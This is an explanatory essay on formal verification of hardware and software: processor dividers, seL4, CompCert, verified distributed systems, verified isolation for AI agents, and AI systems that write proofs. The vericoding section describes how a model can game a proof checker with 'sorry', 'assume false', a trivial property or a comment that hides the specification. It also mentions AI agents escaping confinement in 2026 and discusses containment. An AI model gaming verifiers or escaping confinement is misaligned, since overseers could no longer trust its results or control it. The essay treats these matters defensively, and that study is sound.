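Robert Colwell, the architect of the later Pentium Pro, says instead that engineers shrank a table from the 486 shortly before release. In his account, they had a proof that the change was safe and the testers relied on it, but the proof was wrong. Shirriff rejects this account because the 486 used a simpler division method and had no such table. If Colwell is right, though, the Pentium illustrates why a machine should check such proofs.

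### AMD's K5 divider

AMD, Intel's main competitor, had a machine check the proof for its own divider. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, describe how they verified the division algorithm of the K5 processor with the proof assistant ACL2. The K5 divided by means of microcode, a program stored inside the processor, which took 32 steps. The main theorem was

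divide(p, d, mode) = round(p/d, mode)

The left side is the result of the 32 steps, and the right side is the exact quotient, rounded the way the user selected. The theorem holds for every nonzero d and for numbers with up to 64 significant bits, which includes single, double and extended precision.

The program began by estimating 1/d from a table with 128 entries. It then improved the estimate s twice, by replacing it with s × (2 − s × d). If s is (1 − e)/d, where e is the relative error, the new value is

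(1 − e)(1 + e)/d = (1 − e²)/d

so each step squares the error. The table's error was below 3/512, or about 0.6 percent. After two improvements, and allowing for rounding, it was below 2^−28, or about four parts in a billion.

Moore and colleagues first proved that any table is accurate enough if all its entries pass a simple numerical test. ACL2 then ran the test on the 128 entries in the K5's table in about a hundredth of a second. Checking all 2,048 entries in the Pentium's table would have been just as easy, but it would have helped only if the test followed from a theorem about division. If Intel's engineers had the wrong boundary in mind, comparing the table with that boundary would not have exposed the error.

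Next, the program used the estimate of 1/d to compute the quotient in four pieces and added them up. Rounding twice in this step could give the wrong answer. For example, 2.46 rounds to 2, but if we first round it to 2.5 and then round again, we get 3. The K5 avoided this with "sticky" rounding, which sets the last bit to 1 whenever it discards anything, so the final rounding can still account for the lost part. Moore and colleagues found one lemma about sticky rounding especially hard to prove. The full proof used a library of hundreds of lemmas, and ACL2 took about two hours to recheck it after a change.

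They proved the algorithm correct but assumed that the hardware matched their model, which described the adder, multiplier and rounder as ideal mathematical functions. They revised these descriptions several times after finding small discrepancies with the hardware, but none of the revisions exposed a bug. The theorem did not cover infinities, signed zeros or the special value "not a number", which AMD checked by exhaustive testing.

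### Intel before the Core i7

Intel's proofs were mostly about the circuit's gates. Kaivola and colleagues trace this work back to a research project that verified all the floating-point datapaths of the Pentium Pro. The project showed that such proofs were possible on an industrial design, but it was a one-off.

With the Pentium 4, Intel's product developers took over the work. They maintained the proofs as the design changed and reused parts of them for later processors. They also began to verify the execution engine, one of the four or so large blocks in a processor core, as a whole instead of one unit at a time. For the Core 2, Intel extended the proofs to almost all of the engine's datapaths and reduced testing in the areas they covered.

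Until then, proof had mainly been added on top of full testing, which made it look like a poor investment. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets the credit for them. The few that remain are in obscure parts of the design, so a small verification effort finds nothing and a large one finds only a little. Projects therefore paid for proofs only where a missed bug would be extremely visible and costly, as in arithmetic. Kaivola and Bar Kama note that customers tend to notice faults in the basic datapaths and that Intel cannot patch such faults after sale.

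### Replacing tests on the Core i7

Intel made proof the main way of checking the Core i7's execution cluster. The cluster implemented more than 2,700 microinstructions, the simple operations that the processor translates a program's instructions into. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, for a total of about twenty person-years. The team was about the size of a normal testing team, or perhaps slightly larger. A new processor typically occupied more than 500 engineers for two to three years, so the proofs took at most about 2 percent of the labour.

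The team still ran simple tests early on and some harder ones later, but it dropped coverage-driven testing entirely. In this kind of testing, engineers list every interesting situation they can think of, then run random inputs weighted towards those situations until most of them have occurred. They hope the same inputs will also produce situations nobody thought of. Proving just a few features of a cluster therefore saves little work, because engineers still need the random inputs to reach whatever is missing from their list. Proof can replace these tests only if it covers the whole cluster.

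Writing the specifications took much of the effort. Intel's manuals describe the instructions that programmers use, but many internal microinstructions had little precise documentation. Even where the manuals left a result undefined, older software might depend on what earlier processors did. The designers had also optimised their code so heavily for the expected operating conditions that Kaivola and colleagues call it "almost wrong". To prove that the control logic worked, the team wrote an invariant with about 800 conditions. The invariant was this long largely because the chip saved power by switching off the clocks of idle parts, so the engineers could not assume that a signal would advance every cycle.

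The team reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week, using a fraction of the computing time that a normal set of simulations would need. The nightly runs revealed most of the design errors.

Three bugs nevertheless reached manufactured chips, and Intel had to fix them before production. One occurred when the processor stored certain data as a floating-point number immediately after another unit had produced them. If the data represented negative infinity, the circuit signalled an event incorrectly. The proof was valid but missed this bug because the specification was incomplete. The engineers had marked the signal as "don't care", which means that any value was acceptable.

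Another bug involved the two threads, or independent streams of instructions, that a core can run at once. If both signalled in the same cycle whether they were running 64-bit code, the circuit stored one thread's value for both. Nobody had verified this logic by the time Intel sent the design to the factory, so the bug isn't evidence against formal verification. It does show that a proof is much more useful if it is finished before manufacturing.

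In the remaining case, a program loaded data from an address that crossed the limit of the valid range, and the processor reported the wrong kind of error. The execution cluster had correctly followed the protocol for its exchanges with the memory cluster, but the protocol did not give the result that the processor's instruction set requires. More proofs about the execution cluster would not have caught this flaw. That would have required proving that the protocol led to the right behaviour in the processor as a whole.

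Simulations of the full chip found two more bugs that the proofs had missed. In one case, the circuit and its formal specification both contained material from an earlier project and lacked a change that Intel had meant to make, so the proof correctly showed that they matched. The other bug was in control logic that the team had not yet verified.

Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five misses to wrong specifications and two to unfinished work. They found no case in which a completed proof had passed a circuit that violated a correct specification. They also report that fewer bugs reached silicon from the execution cluster than from any other. However, they don't give the figures for the other clusters, and the execution cluster was probably the easiest to specify. Intel had also applied proof to it for years, so the team could reuse code and experience that a newcomer would lack.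 The result is good evidence that proof can compete with testing in cost and quality on a well-understood part of a chip, but much weaker evidence about parts that nobody has verified before.

### Half precision and double-precision division

According to Kaivola and Bar Kama, Intel's engineers have formally verified the datapaths of every Core execution engine since 2005, and a typical engine now has more than 5,000 microinstructions. For a long time, engineers had to split the proofs for the most difficult operations into stages, a method called decomposition. In 2022 Kaivola and Bar Kama reported that they had verified all the arithmetic operations on half-precision (16-bit) numbers, including division and square root, without decomposition.

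They compared each operation's inputs and outputs directly with the specification, which makes a proof easier to maintain. They still had to split the hardest operations into cases by input value. The proofs for division and square root took six to eight weeks, whereas the same task at higher precision usually takes several quarters. For fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c and rounds only once, the time fell from several quarters to a couple of weeks.

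The engineers found the first obscure bug in less than a week. One bug they describe occurred only with very specific values for the three inputs to fused multiply-add. The processor was in a mode that replaces extremely small results with zero. The exact result was slightly too small to keep, but it lay exactly halfway between two candidates for rounding, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it up to the smallest number the mode allows. The circuit returned zero instead. Three 16-bit inputs have 2^48 possible combinations, or about 280 trillion, so random tests would have been unlikely to find this one.

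The success depended on the short format, which stores ten mantissa bits. Double-precision numbers store 52, and their dividers still need decomposition. Engineers have carried out such proofs since the 1990s. Moore and colleagues verified the K5's division algorithm for double precision, and Intel verified the Pentium 4's divider by combining BDDs, decomposition and theorem proving. *Formal Verification of Division and Square Root Implementations, an Oracle Report* (Rager, Ebergen and colleagues, 2016) describes a project to verify Oracle's new 32-bit and 64-bit dividers with ACL2.

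In 2023 a divide-and-conquer proof of a double-precision divider reportedly took seven and a half hours to run, short enough to repeat overnight whenever the design changes. But the running time does not include finding a suitable way to divide the proof, which usually takes the most effort.

Engineers elsewhere use the same strategy. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025), from the chip maker Infineon, describes a proof for floating-point arithmetic that proceeds in modular stages, with a language model writing some of the properties. But *Novel Paradigm in Formally Verifying Complex Algorithms* reports that many arithmetic algorithms in modern graphics chips are hard to verify completely, and part of its approach is to look for bugs using divide and conquer.

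### Matrix units for AI

Much of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, and AI chips have special units for this. Intel's units compute R = A × B + C, where each letter stands for a matrix of floating-point numbers. If each entry of R is the sum of four products and one number from C, the entry depends on nine inputs. In double precision, those inputs have 2^576 possible combinations, or about 10^173.

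Morini, Zorn and colleagues describe in *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Units* how Intel verified these units against a C++ reference model. The proof could only be as good as this model, so they checked the library behind it. For very short number formats, they exhaustively tested the library's operations against a separate library. The same code handles all formats, so these tests also gave some evidence that it was correct for long ones. For common formats, they formally proved that the library's results matched those of an established public library.

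Because verifying every entry of R separately would have been slow, the engineers proved that the unit computed one entry in the first row correctly and used the symmetry of matrix multiplication to cover the rest. Swapping two columns of B and the same two columns of C should swap the corresponding columns of R and change nothing else. The engineers ran two copies of the circuit side by side, swapped the columns in one, and proved that the results differed only by that swap. The circuit therefore computes the other entries in the first row correctly too, and a similar argument covers the remaining rows.

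Double-precision multiplication was the main obstacle. Commercial tools contain special solvers that recognise common multiplier designs, but Intel's designers had added power-saving features that prevented the solvers from recognising this one. So the engineers had to guide the tool through the circuit's method in four stages.

*Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Designs* describes more than 20 obscure bugs found across several units, some of which random simulation would almost certainly have missed. Half of the bugs are numerical, and a quarter concern the residue, a redundant value that the hardware computes to check its own results. After the designers fixed the bugs, even the longest full proof took less than 24 hours.

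Morini and colleagues call the corrected units "bug-free". More precisely, the circuits agree with the C++ model for every input sequence that the assumptions allow. The engineers proved many of these assumptions separately and also monitored them in ordinary simulations, which sometimes exposed mistakes in the test setup. The proof gives a strong guarantee about matrix arithmetic, but a neural network running on a verified chip can still misidentify a pedestrian.

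### Whole processors

No result described so far covers an entire processor. Even on the Core i7, Intel relied on simulation to check that the clusters worked together and that the chip as a whole carried out its instruction set. The engineers' model of the execution cluster included the signals it exchanged with the memory system, but not the memory or caches themselves. A complex instruction such as cosine runs as a sequence of microinstructions, so proving each microinstruction correct does not prove that the sequence computes a cosine. Kaivola and colleagues compare the microcode's complexity with that of an entire cluster.

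Testing continued after manufacture, and Intel usually needed another nine to twelve months to turn the first chips into a product ready for sale. Tests on real chips run far faster than simulation and can also expose electrical faults. Shirriff reports that some early chips of the 386, an older Intel processor, multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. The cause was a physical layout that left too little electrical margin, which a proof about the logic gates would not have revealed.

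### Leaks that no specification mentioned

A processor can give the correct result for every instruction and still leak secret data. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits how most fast processors handle instructions. When such a processor doesn't yet know which instructions come next, it guesses, carries them out in advance, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still changes which data are in the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can deduce secret data by timing later memory accesses. The proofs of arithmetic units covered whether the results of operations were correct, but did not cover timing or the cache, so they could all be valid for a processor that was vulnerable to Spectre.

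After Spectre and the related Meltdown attack, Intel's engineers looked for leaks in the execution cluster. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) focused on operations whose results the specification left partly or fully undefined, such as division by zero. Nobody had checked what the circuit put on its output wires in these cases. The output might be data left over from an earlier operation, because switching off a clock to save power can leave old values in the circuit.

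The engineers had no specification of the correct result, so in effect they used a weaker one, that the output may depend only on expected data. They could check this because in symbolic simulation the formula on an output wire shows which input variables the output depends on. A variable that doesn't belong to the current operation is suspicious, whatever the result should be.

Of about 2,000 microinstructions, 10.6 percent had a result that was at least partly undefined. Most of these passed the check, but about 44, or 2.2 percent of all microinstructions, failed. Bar Kama and Kaivola traced the failures to several possible data leaks that Intel had not known about. The work took six to eight weeks. It covered only the data on the cluster's output wires, not timing, so it could not have found Spectre. Existing tools could check the right property fairly quickly once somebody had thought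 of it, but years of earlier proofs had not revealed that it was missing.

### Results across the industry

Intel's proofs cover some of the best-specified hardware in the industry, and they don't show how chip projects fare in general. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), conducted with Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 people. Of these, 320 worked on chips designed for manufacture and the rest on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Only 5 percent of the first group reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Most projects needed several rounds of correction and manufacture, known as respins. Verification took up about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

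Siemens sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that verification is difficult. The survey sample also includes a particularly large share of engineers working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex designs. In 2024 Siemens changed how it recruits participants, which makes comparisons with earlier surveys less reliable, but it kept the new method in 2026.

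The decline doesn't show that proof has failed. Errors in logic are still a major cause of respins, but survey participants also blamed firmware, power, clocking, timing, safety and security. A chip with a flawless divider still needs a respin if it draws too much power or if two of its blocks interpret the signals between them differently. Siemens does not claim that any single factor explains the decline, and its headline figures don't separate the parts of a chip that engineers had proved correct from those they had only tested.

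## What has proof achieved for ordinary software, including software that runs AI models?

A flawless chip can still run a faulty program. Researchers have proved some important programs correct, including the core of an operating system and most of a compiler. But these programs are small by commercial standards, and the proofs took years.

### Why software is harder than circuits

A circuit has a fixed number of flip-flops, but a program can request more memory as it runs and build lists or trees of any size. A gigabyte of memory holds eight billion bits, far too many for the methods that explore a circuit's states. A proof about software usually has to cover lists of any length.

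Loops cause further trouble. An operation in an arithmetic unit finishes after a fixed number of cycles, but a loop may run any number of times. This short program computes a^b, where a and b are whole numbers and b is not negative:

```
r = 1,  x = a,  n = b
while n > 0:
    if n is odd:  r = r × x
    x = x × x
    n = n / 2, rounded down
```

For a = 3 and b = 5, the loop runs three times.

| Rounds completed | r | x | n | r × x^n |
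|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 243 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 243 |
| 2 | 3 | 81 | 1 | 243 |
| 3 | 243 | 6,561 | 0 | 243 |

The last column never changes. The statement "r × x^n = a^b" is a loop invariant, which means that it holds at the start and every round preserves it. It is the loop's equivalent of a circuit's inductive invariant. To prove that every round preserves it, suppose it holds at the start of a round. If n is even, say 2m, the round replaces x with x² and n with m, and r × (x²)^m = r × x^(2m). If n is odd, say 2m + 1, the round also multiplies r by x, and (r × x) × (x²)^m = r × x^(2m+1). When the loop stops, n is 0, so x^n is 1 and r = a^b. The loop must stop because n is a whole number that shrinks in every round.

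The algebra is easy once we have the invariant, but somebody has to find it. The specification covers only the final value of r, and the program never computes r × x^n. Tools can find many simple invariants automatically, but this one is an arithmetic relation of the kind that IC3 fails to find for circuits. In a large system, the invariants also depend on how the designers intended the parts to work together.

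Like Dijkstra's proof about remainders, this one assumes exact arithmetic. That assumption can fail in C, the language of most operating systems. With 32-bit signed integers, the program fails when computing 3^17, even though the answer, 129,140,163, would fit. Its last round needlessly squares 3^16, and the result is too large to store. C leaves the behaviour of such a program undefined, so a compiler may translate it into anything. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 version of the language.

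Concurrency makes proof even harder. If two threads each read a shared counter that starts at 0, add 1 and write the result back, both may read 0 before either writes, and the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. A proof needs invariants that hold at every point where another thread might take a step.

Finally, most software has no precise specification. Floating-point units have IEEE 754, but hardly anyone has written down exactly what an email program should do. Yang and colleagues note that compiler bugs often occur in optimisations whose conditions for safe use nobody stated precisely.

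### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor, so nothing can protect other programs from a bug in it. A microkernel keeps this part small by leaving device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers in Sydney completed the main correctness proof in July 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes that proof and the ones that followed. By then the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, for a program of roughly 10,000 lines.

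The team described the kernel at several levels. The abstract specification defines the effect of each system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel, but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The C code and the binary file that the processor runs are the lower levels. The proofs show that each level refines the one above it, meaning that it does only what the higher level allows. For example, if the abstract specification allows the kernel to run any ready thread, the C code may always choose the first one in a list.

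Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement step. One kind of invariant concerns lists in which each item points to the next one and back to the previous one. Adding an item briefly breaks this pattern, so the proof has to show that the kernel always restores it and that no other part of the kernel damages it. Other invariants justify shortcuts. The kernel may reuse a block of memory only if nothing still refers to it. Searching all of memory for references would be slow, so the kernel makes one quick comparison instead, and a chain of invariants shows that this is enough.

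The team also designed the kernel to be easier to verify. Most system calls first check their arguments without changing anything, then carry out an operation that cannot fail. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for waiting ones only at a few chosen points. The proof covers a single processor core, so it largely avoids the problem of concurrency. These choices slowed the kernel only slightly. Sending a message between programs took 227 clock cycles, compared with 206 in a similar unverified kernel.

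Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and it always behaves as the abstract specification allows. No program can subvert it with a malformed request or a buffer overflow. Further proofs show that a program cannot change data (integrity) or read it (confidentiality) without authorisation.

Confidentiality was harder to prove because refinement does not preserve it automatically. Suppose a specification allows a variable to become either 0 or 1. C code that chooses the value according to another program's secret bit meets this specification but leaks the secret. The team therefore had to remove such free choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months.

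The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, some handwritten assembly code and the cache management all work correctly. The security proofs also assume that devices cannot write directly to memory and that the system's configuration matches the intended policy. Like the arithmetic proofs that could not rule out Spectre, they do not cover timing, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that seL4 has known timing leaks.

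Verifying the C code exposed 144 defects, many of them simple typos that could crash the kernel or open a security hole. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had previously found 16. Dedicated testing might have found more, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof.

### What a proved line of code costs

Klein and colleagues recorded the labour in unusual detail.

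| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and proof of the C code | 11.5 |
| Proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Checking the binary against the C code | 2 |

The first three items add up to 22.7 person-years, or $362 per line of code. The team estimated that repeating the work for a similar kernel with the existing tools would take eight person-years, or $127 per line.

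They concluded that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software. This compares the eight person-years with the four that a standard formula predicts for an unverified kernel, so both numbers are estimates. Pistachio, a similar unverified kernel, took about six person-years, which makes seL4 itself almost four times as expensive. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, puts the ratio at two to three, excluding the one-off investment in tools. Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, gives $20 to $40 per line as the usual cost of firmware, so seL4 cost 9 to 18 times as much per line. However, the rule of thumb for software at the second-highest level of a common security certification is $1,000 per line, and that level requires no proof about the code itself. Proof was therefore already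 good value where a failure would be disastrous, but not for most other software.

Changes to the kernel require more proof work. Local optimisations usually needed little, and one simple new system call took about a week. But when the developers added a new kind of permission that the kernel creates and deletes as it runs, they changed less than 5 percent of the code and needed about a person-year to repair the proofs. The new feature broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on.

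At seL4's rates, verifying a million lines of code would cost between $127 million and $362 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because every new feature has to preserve the invariants of the old ones. Klein and colleagues considered Linux far too large to verify. These costs are for human labour, so AI systems that write proofs may reduce them.

### CompCert and the problem of the compiler

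A proof about C code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler mistranslates the code. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that if it successfully translates a program free of undefined behaviour, the assembly code behaves as the source does.

Yang and colleagues tested this by writing Csmith, a program that generates random C programs while avoiding undefined behaviour. They translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler responsible probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

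CompCert was no exception at first, but its bugs were in its unverified front end and its model of the PowerPC processor. The front end, which reads the source code, had six similar bugs. One caused the expression −1 <= (1 && x) to be evaluated as false, although "1 && x" is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should always be true. Two more bugs arose because the processor model omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the model, but CompCert could produce instructions with numbers too large for the real processor. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected this output.

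Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong-code bugs in CompCert and found none in its verified optimisations. Optimisers were the main source of the bugs they found in GCC. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong-code bugs. These results are among the best evidence that proof removes the errors it covers. However, the tests did not include programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, because their test generator, Csmith, could not yet produce them.

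Testing later narrowed the difference. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran two more batches of a million random programs each. He found no bugs in CompCert, and GCC failed once in the first batch and not at all in the second. Years of testing and fixing bugs can evidently make a compiler very reliable, at least on programs like those in the tests, while CompCert's proof also covers other programs.

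The seL4 team also removed the compiler from the trusted base, but it kept GCC and used automatic provers to check that the kernel's binary matched its C code. The check succeeded for all the functions in the original proof at a moderate level of optimisation, and for 214 of 266 at the usual, higher level. The team has to repeat the check whenever the kernel changes, whereas CompCert's compiler was proved correct once for all programs.

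### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, often so that it can keep working if one fails. Messages may arrive late, twice or not at all, and the protocols that handle this are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, wrote tests, and simulated faulty networks and disks.

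"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reported 16 bugs in the three systems it examined. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in verification tools and two in specifications. More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the protocols. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

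Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang, which defeats the purpose of a system built to survive failures. Verdi's shim assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when it received only part of one. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so a duplicate could overwrite newer data with old. In Verdi, a client could also hide a second command inside the name of the item it requested, and the server would then give wrong answers to later requests.

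None of this contradicts the proofs. Lecture slides from the University of Washington list the "thin, unverified shim" as part of Verdi's trusted base, along with the proof assistant, the programming language and the operating system. All eight bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in Verdi were in the shim. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee still held whenever the network behaved as the proof assumed.

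The other five bugs weakened the proofs themselves. IronFleet's server correctly ignored duplicate requests, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, a test was supposed to check that a photo was present whenever a post about it was, but it checked for the post twice instead of checking for the photo, so it could not fail.

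The most serious case involved two bugs in IronFleet's tools. The program that searches for proofs crashed at launch because of incompatible library files, and another tool treated the crash as a success. The second tool would then approve any program, including one that asserted something false.

The study covered only three research prototypes, so it is weak evidence of how common such bugs are elsewhere. But it suggests testing the boundary between verified and unverified code, where a few hundred lines contained most of the bugs. A toolkit that concentrated on this boundary detected 13 of the 16.

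Many companies verify only a protocol's design and then write the code by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that verifying the design prevents a great many bugs, but that the code still departs from the design and the formal specification rarely covers everything. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with what Fonseca and colleagues found.

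### Verified software around an AI model

These methods can also secure the software around an AI model. A kernel proof like seL4's covers anything an ordinary program might do, including deliberate attacks, so it holds whether the program is a text editor or a neural network with billions of weights. Nobody needs to understand the network, and a more capable model cannot break the guarantee as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Containment has become a practical concern because in 2026 AI agents escaped test environments meant to confine them.

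The clearest deployed example is the Nitro Isolation Engine of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider. Cloud customers share computers by running virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart. Mulligan (2025) announced the engine to researchers in December 2025. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS made it generally available in June 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor, and that these servers are the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation.

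According to Klein and colleagues, an earlier project to verify Microsoft's hypervisor Hyper-V gave up and demonstrated its methods on a tiny model hypervisor instead. AWS chose a smaller target. It moved all access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices into a small component, written in the programming language Rust, that the rest of the hypervisor has to go through. The PLDI conference tutorial *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the component as designed for verification from the start. Even so, the proofs run to more than 330,000 lines, according to an AWS figure reported in The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*. They are checked with the same proof assistant as seL4's.

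Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS proved that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data, that each verified operation does what its specification requires, and that the code never causes a runtime error or accesses memory improperly. At launch the proofs covered only the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and they assumed that the Rust compiler and the hardware were correct.

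Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", which overstates the result, because AWS verified only the core operations of one component. The rest of the hypervisor still schedules the virtual machines, so a fault there could stop a customer's work without violating the isolation property. The account also comes from AWS itself, which planned to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Their findings would be better evidence.

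AWS promotes Graviton5 for AI agents. If an agent runs in one of these virtual machines, the proof shows that the agent cannot use a bug in the verified operations to read or alter another customer's data. The proof does not restrict what the agent does inside its own machine or sends over network connections its owner has allowed. Large models usually run on separate AI chips, so the proof may protect the machine where an agent runs its code but not the one that holds the model's weights.

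A verified kernel can enforce finer boundaries within a single computer. The confidentiality proof for seL4 allows a policy that lets information flow from a secret compartment to a filter, and from the filter to a public compartment, but never directly from secret to public. A developer could put a model in the first compartment, a checking program in the second and the network connection in the third. The kernel would then guarantee that the model's messages reach the network only through the filter, except through timing signals and other channels the proof does not cover. It would not guarantee that the filter detects harmful messages.

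Proofs about cryptographic libraries and access-policy engines have similar limits. A proof about a cryptographic library can show that the code computes exactly the function that a published standard defines. It cannot show that the cipher is unbreakable, and it offers no protection if an agent has legitimate access to the key. An access-policy engine decides whether a program may carry out a requested action, and a proof can show that the engine grants a request exactly when the written rules permit it.

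If those rules allow an agent to edit a company's accounts and email its customers, the agent could enter false figures or send every customer a fraudulent invoice while the kernel, the isolation layer, the encryption and the policy engine all work exactly as proved. Stricter rules could prevent some of this, for instance by limiting emails per hour. But a rule against fraudulent invoices needs a precise definition of fraud. Some researchers propose proving that an agent's actions will do no harm, which would also require a mathematical model of how those actions affect the world.

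## Does AI that writes proofs remove the cost?

The seL4 proofs took years because people wrote them. AI systems can now write proofs too, and in 2026 two researchers used such systems to verify an operating system kernel in about three months. As a result, proofs are becoming much less work to produce, but people still have to decide what the proofs should show.

### Why an untrusted AI can supply proofs

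Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. For the program that computes a^b, somebody had to think of the invariant r × x^n = a^b, but a few lines of algebra confirmed it. A proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. A large language model, a neural network trained to produce text and code, often makes mistakes in its reasoning. When it writes proofs, a mistake wastes only computing time, because the proof assistant rejects the faulty proof and the model can try again.

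The checker still has to process the whole proof, and some true statements may have only extremely long proofs. Checking the proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is the one people needed.

### Generate, check, repair

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure for getting a model to generate verified code from a formal specification. They call this "vericoding", as opposed to "vibe coding", in which a model writes unverified code from a description in ordinary language. A control program gives the model a file containing the specification, with gaps for the code and the proof. The model fills the gaps, and the control program runs the verifier. If the verifier reports errors, the control program sends them back to the model for another attempt. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks.

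Suppose the specification requires a function that returns a^b, and the language is Dafny. Dafny's verifier leaves most of the detailed reasoning to an automatic solver. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, so they cannot overflow. The exchange might go as follows.

1. The model writes the usual loop but no invariant. Dafny reports that it cannot prove that the result equals a^b, because the solver has no information about r after the loop.
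2. The model adds the invariant. Dafny now reports that it cannot prove that every round preserves it, because the solver has no rule for turning (x × x)^m into x^(2m).
3. The model states this rule as a lemma and proves it by induction on m. Dafny accepts the file.

A model can also get a file accepted without proving anything. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny, "assume false" lets the verifier derive any statement. A model could also replace the required property with "true". Bursuc and colleagues used a script to search each answer for such tricks and prevented the models from changing the specification. They also expected that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, hiding the specification in between from the verifier, but no model did.

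### From 27 percent to nearly all

Benchmarks for verified code differ in how much the model must write. According to a comparison in *P³* (2026), DafnyBench supplies the specification and the code, so the model writes only the proof, while AlgoVeri supplies only the specification. *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, and a similar set called CLEVER also test whether a model can write the specification from a description in words.

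In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues reported results for nine models on a new collection of 12,504 specifications. At least one model succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. The best single model in each language succeeded on 68, 31 and 18 percent, respectively. Lean usually needs a more explicit proof than the other two, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' training included much more Lean mathematics than Lean code verification. On DafnyBench, the best single-model score had already risen from 68 to 89 percent in little more than a year.

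By October 2026, AI systems could solve nearly all the tasks in several of these benchmarks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system developed largely at AWS that runs Anthropic's model Fable 5 without further training. An agent working on a theorem can delegate parts of it to helper agents, each with its own copy of the project. These helpers may attempt a lemma dozens of times, but they return only the finished lemma, so failed attempts don't fill the first agent's limited working memory. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. EasyProver fixes the theorem's statement in advance, and a separate program accepts a proof only if it has no gaps and relies only on approved axioms.

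The table compares EasyProver with earlier results. The earlier results for AlgoVeri and CLEVER come from *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system that is given both the program and its formal specification.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier result | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 4.9% (2025) | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 62.3% (March 2026) | 100% |
| NTP4VC, from existing verification projects | 600 | 3.0% (early 2026) | 99.5% |
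| CLEVER | 161 | 54.0% (March 2026) | 79.0% of 143 usable tasks |
| AEGIS, new and harder | 2,000 | none | 52.7% |

Unlike the earlier figures, which count only proofs, EasyProver's also include tasks where it proved that the stated theorem was false. There were nine of these in NTP4VC.

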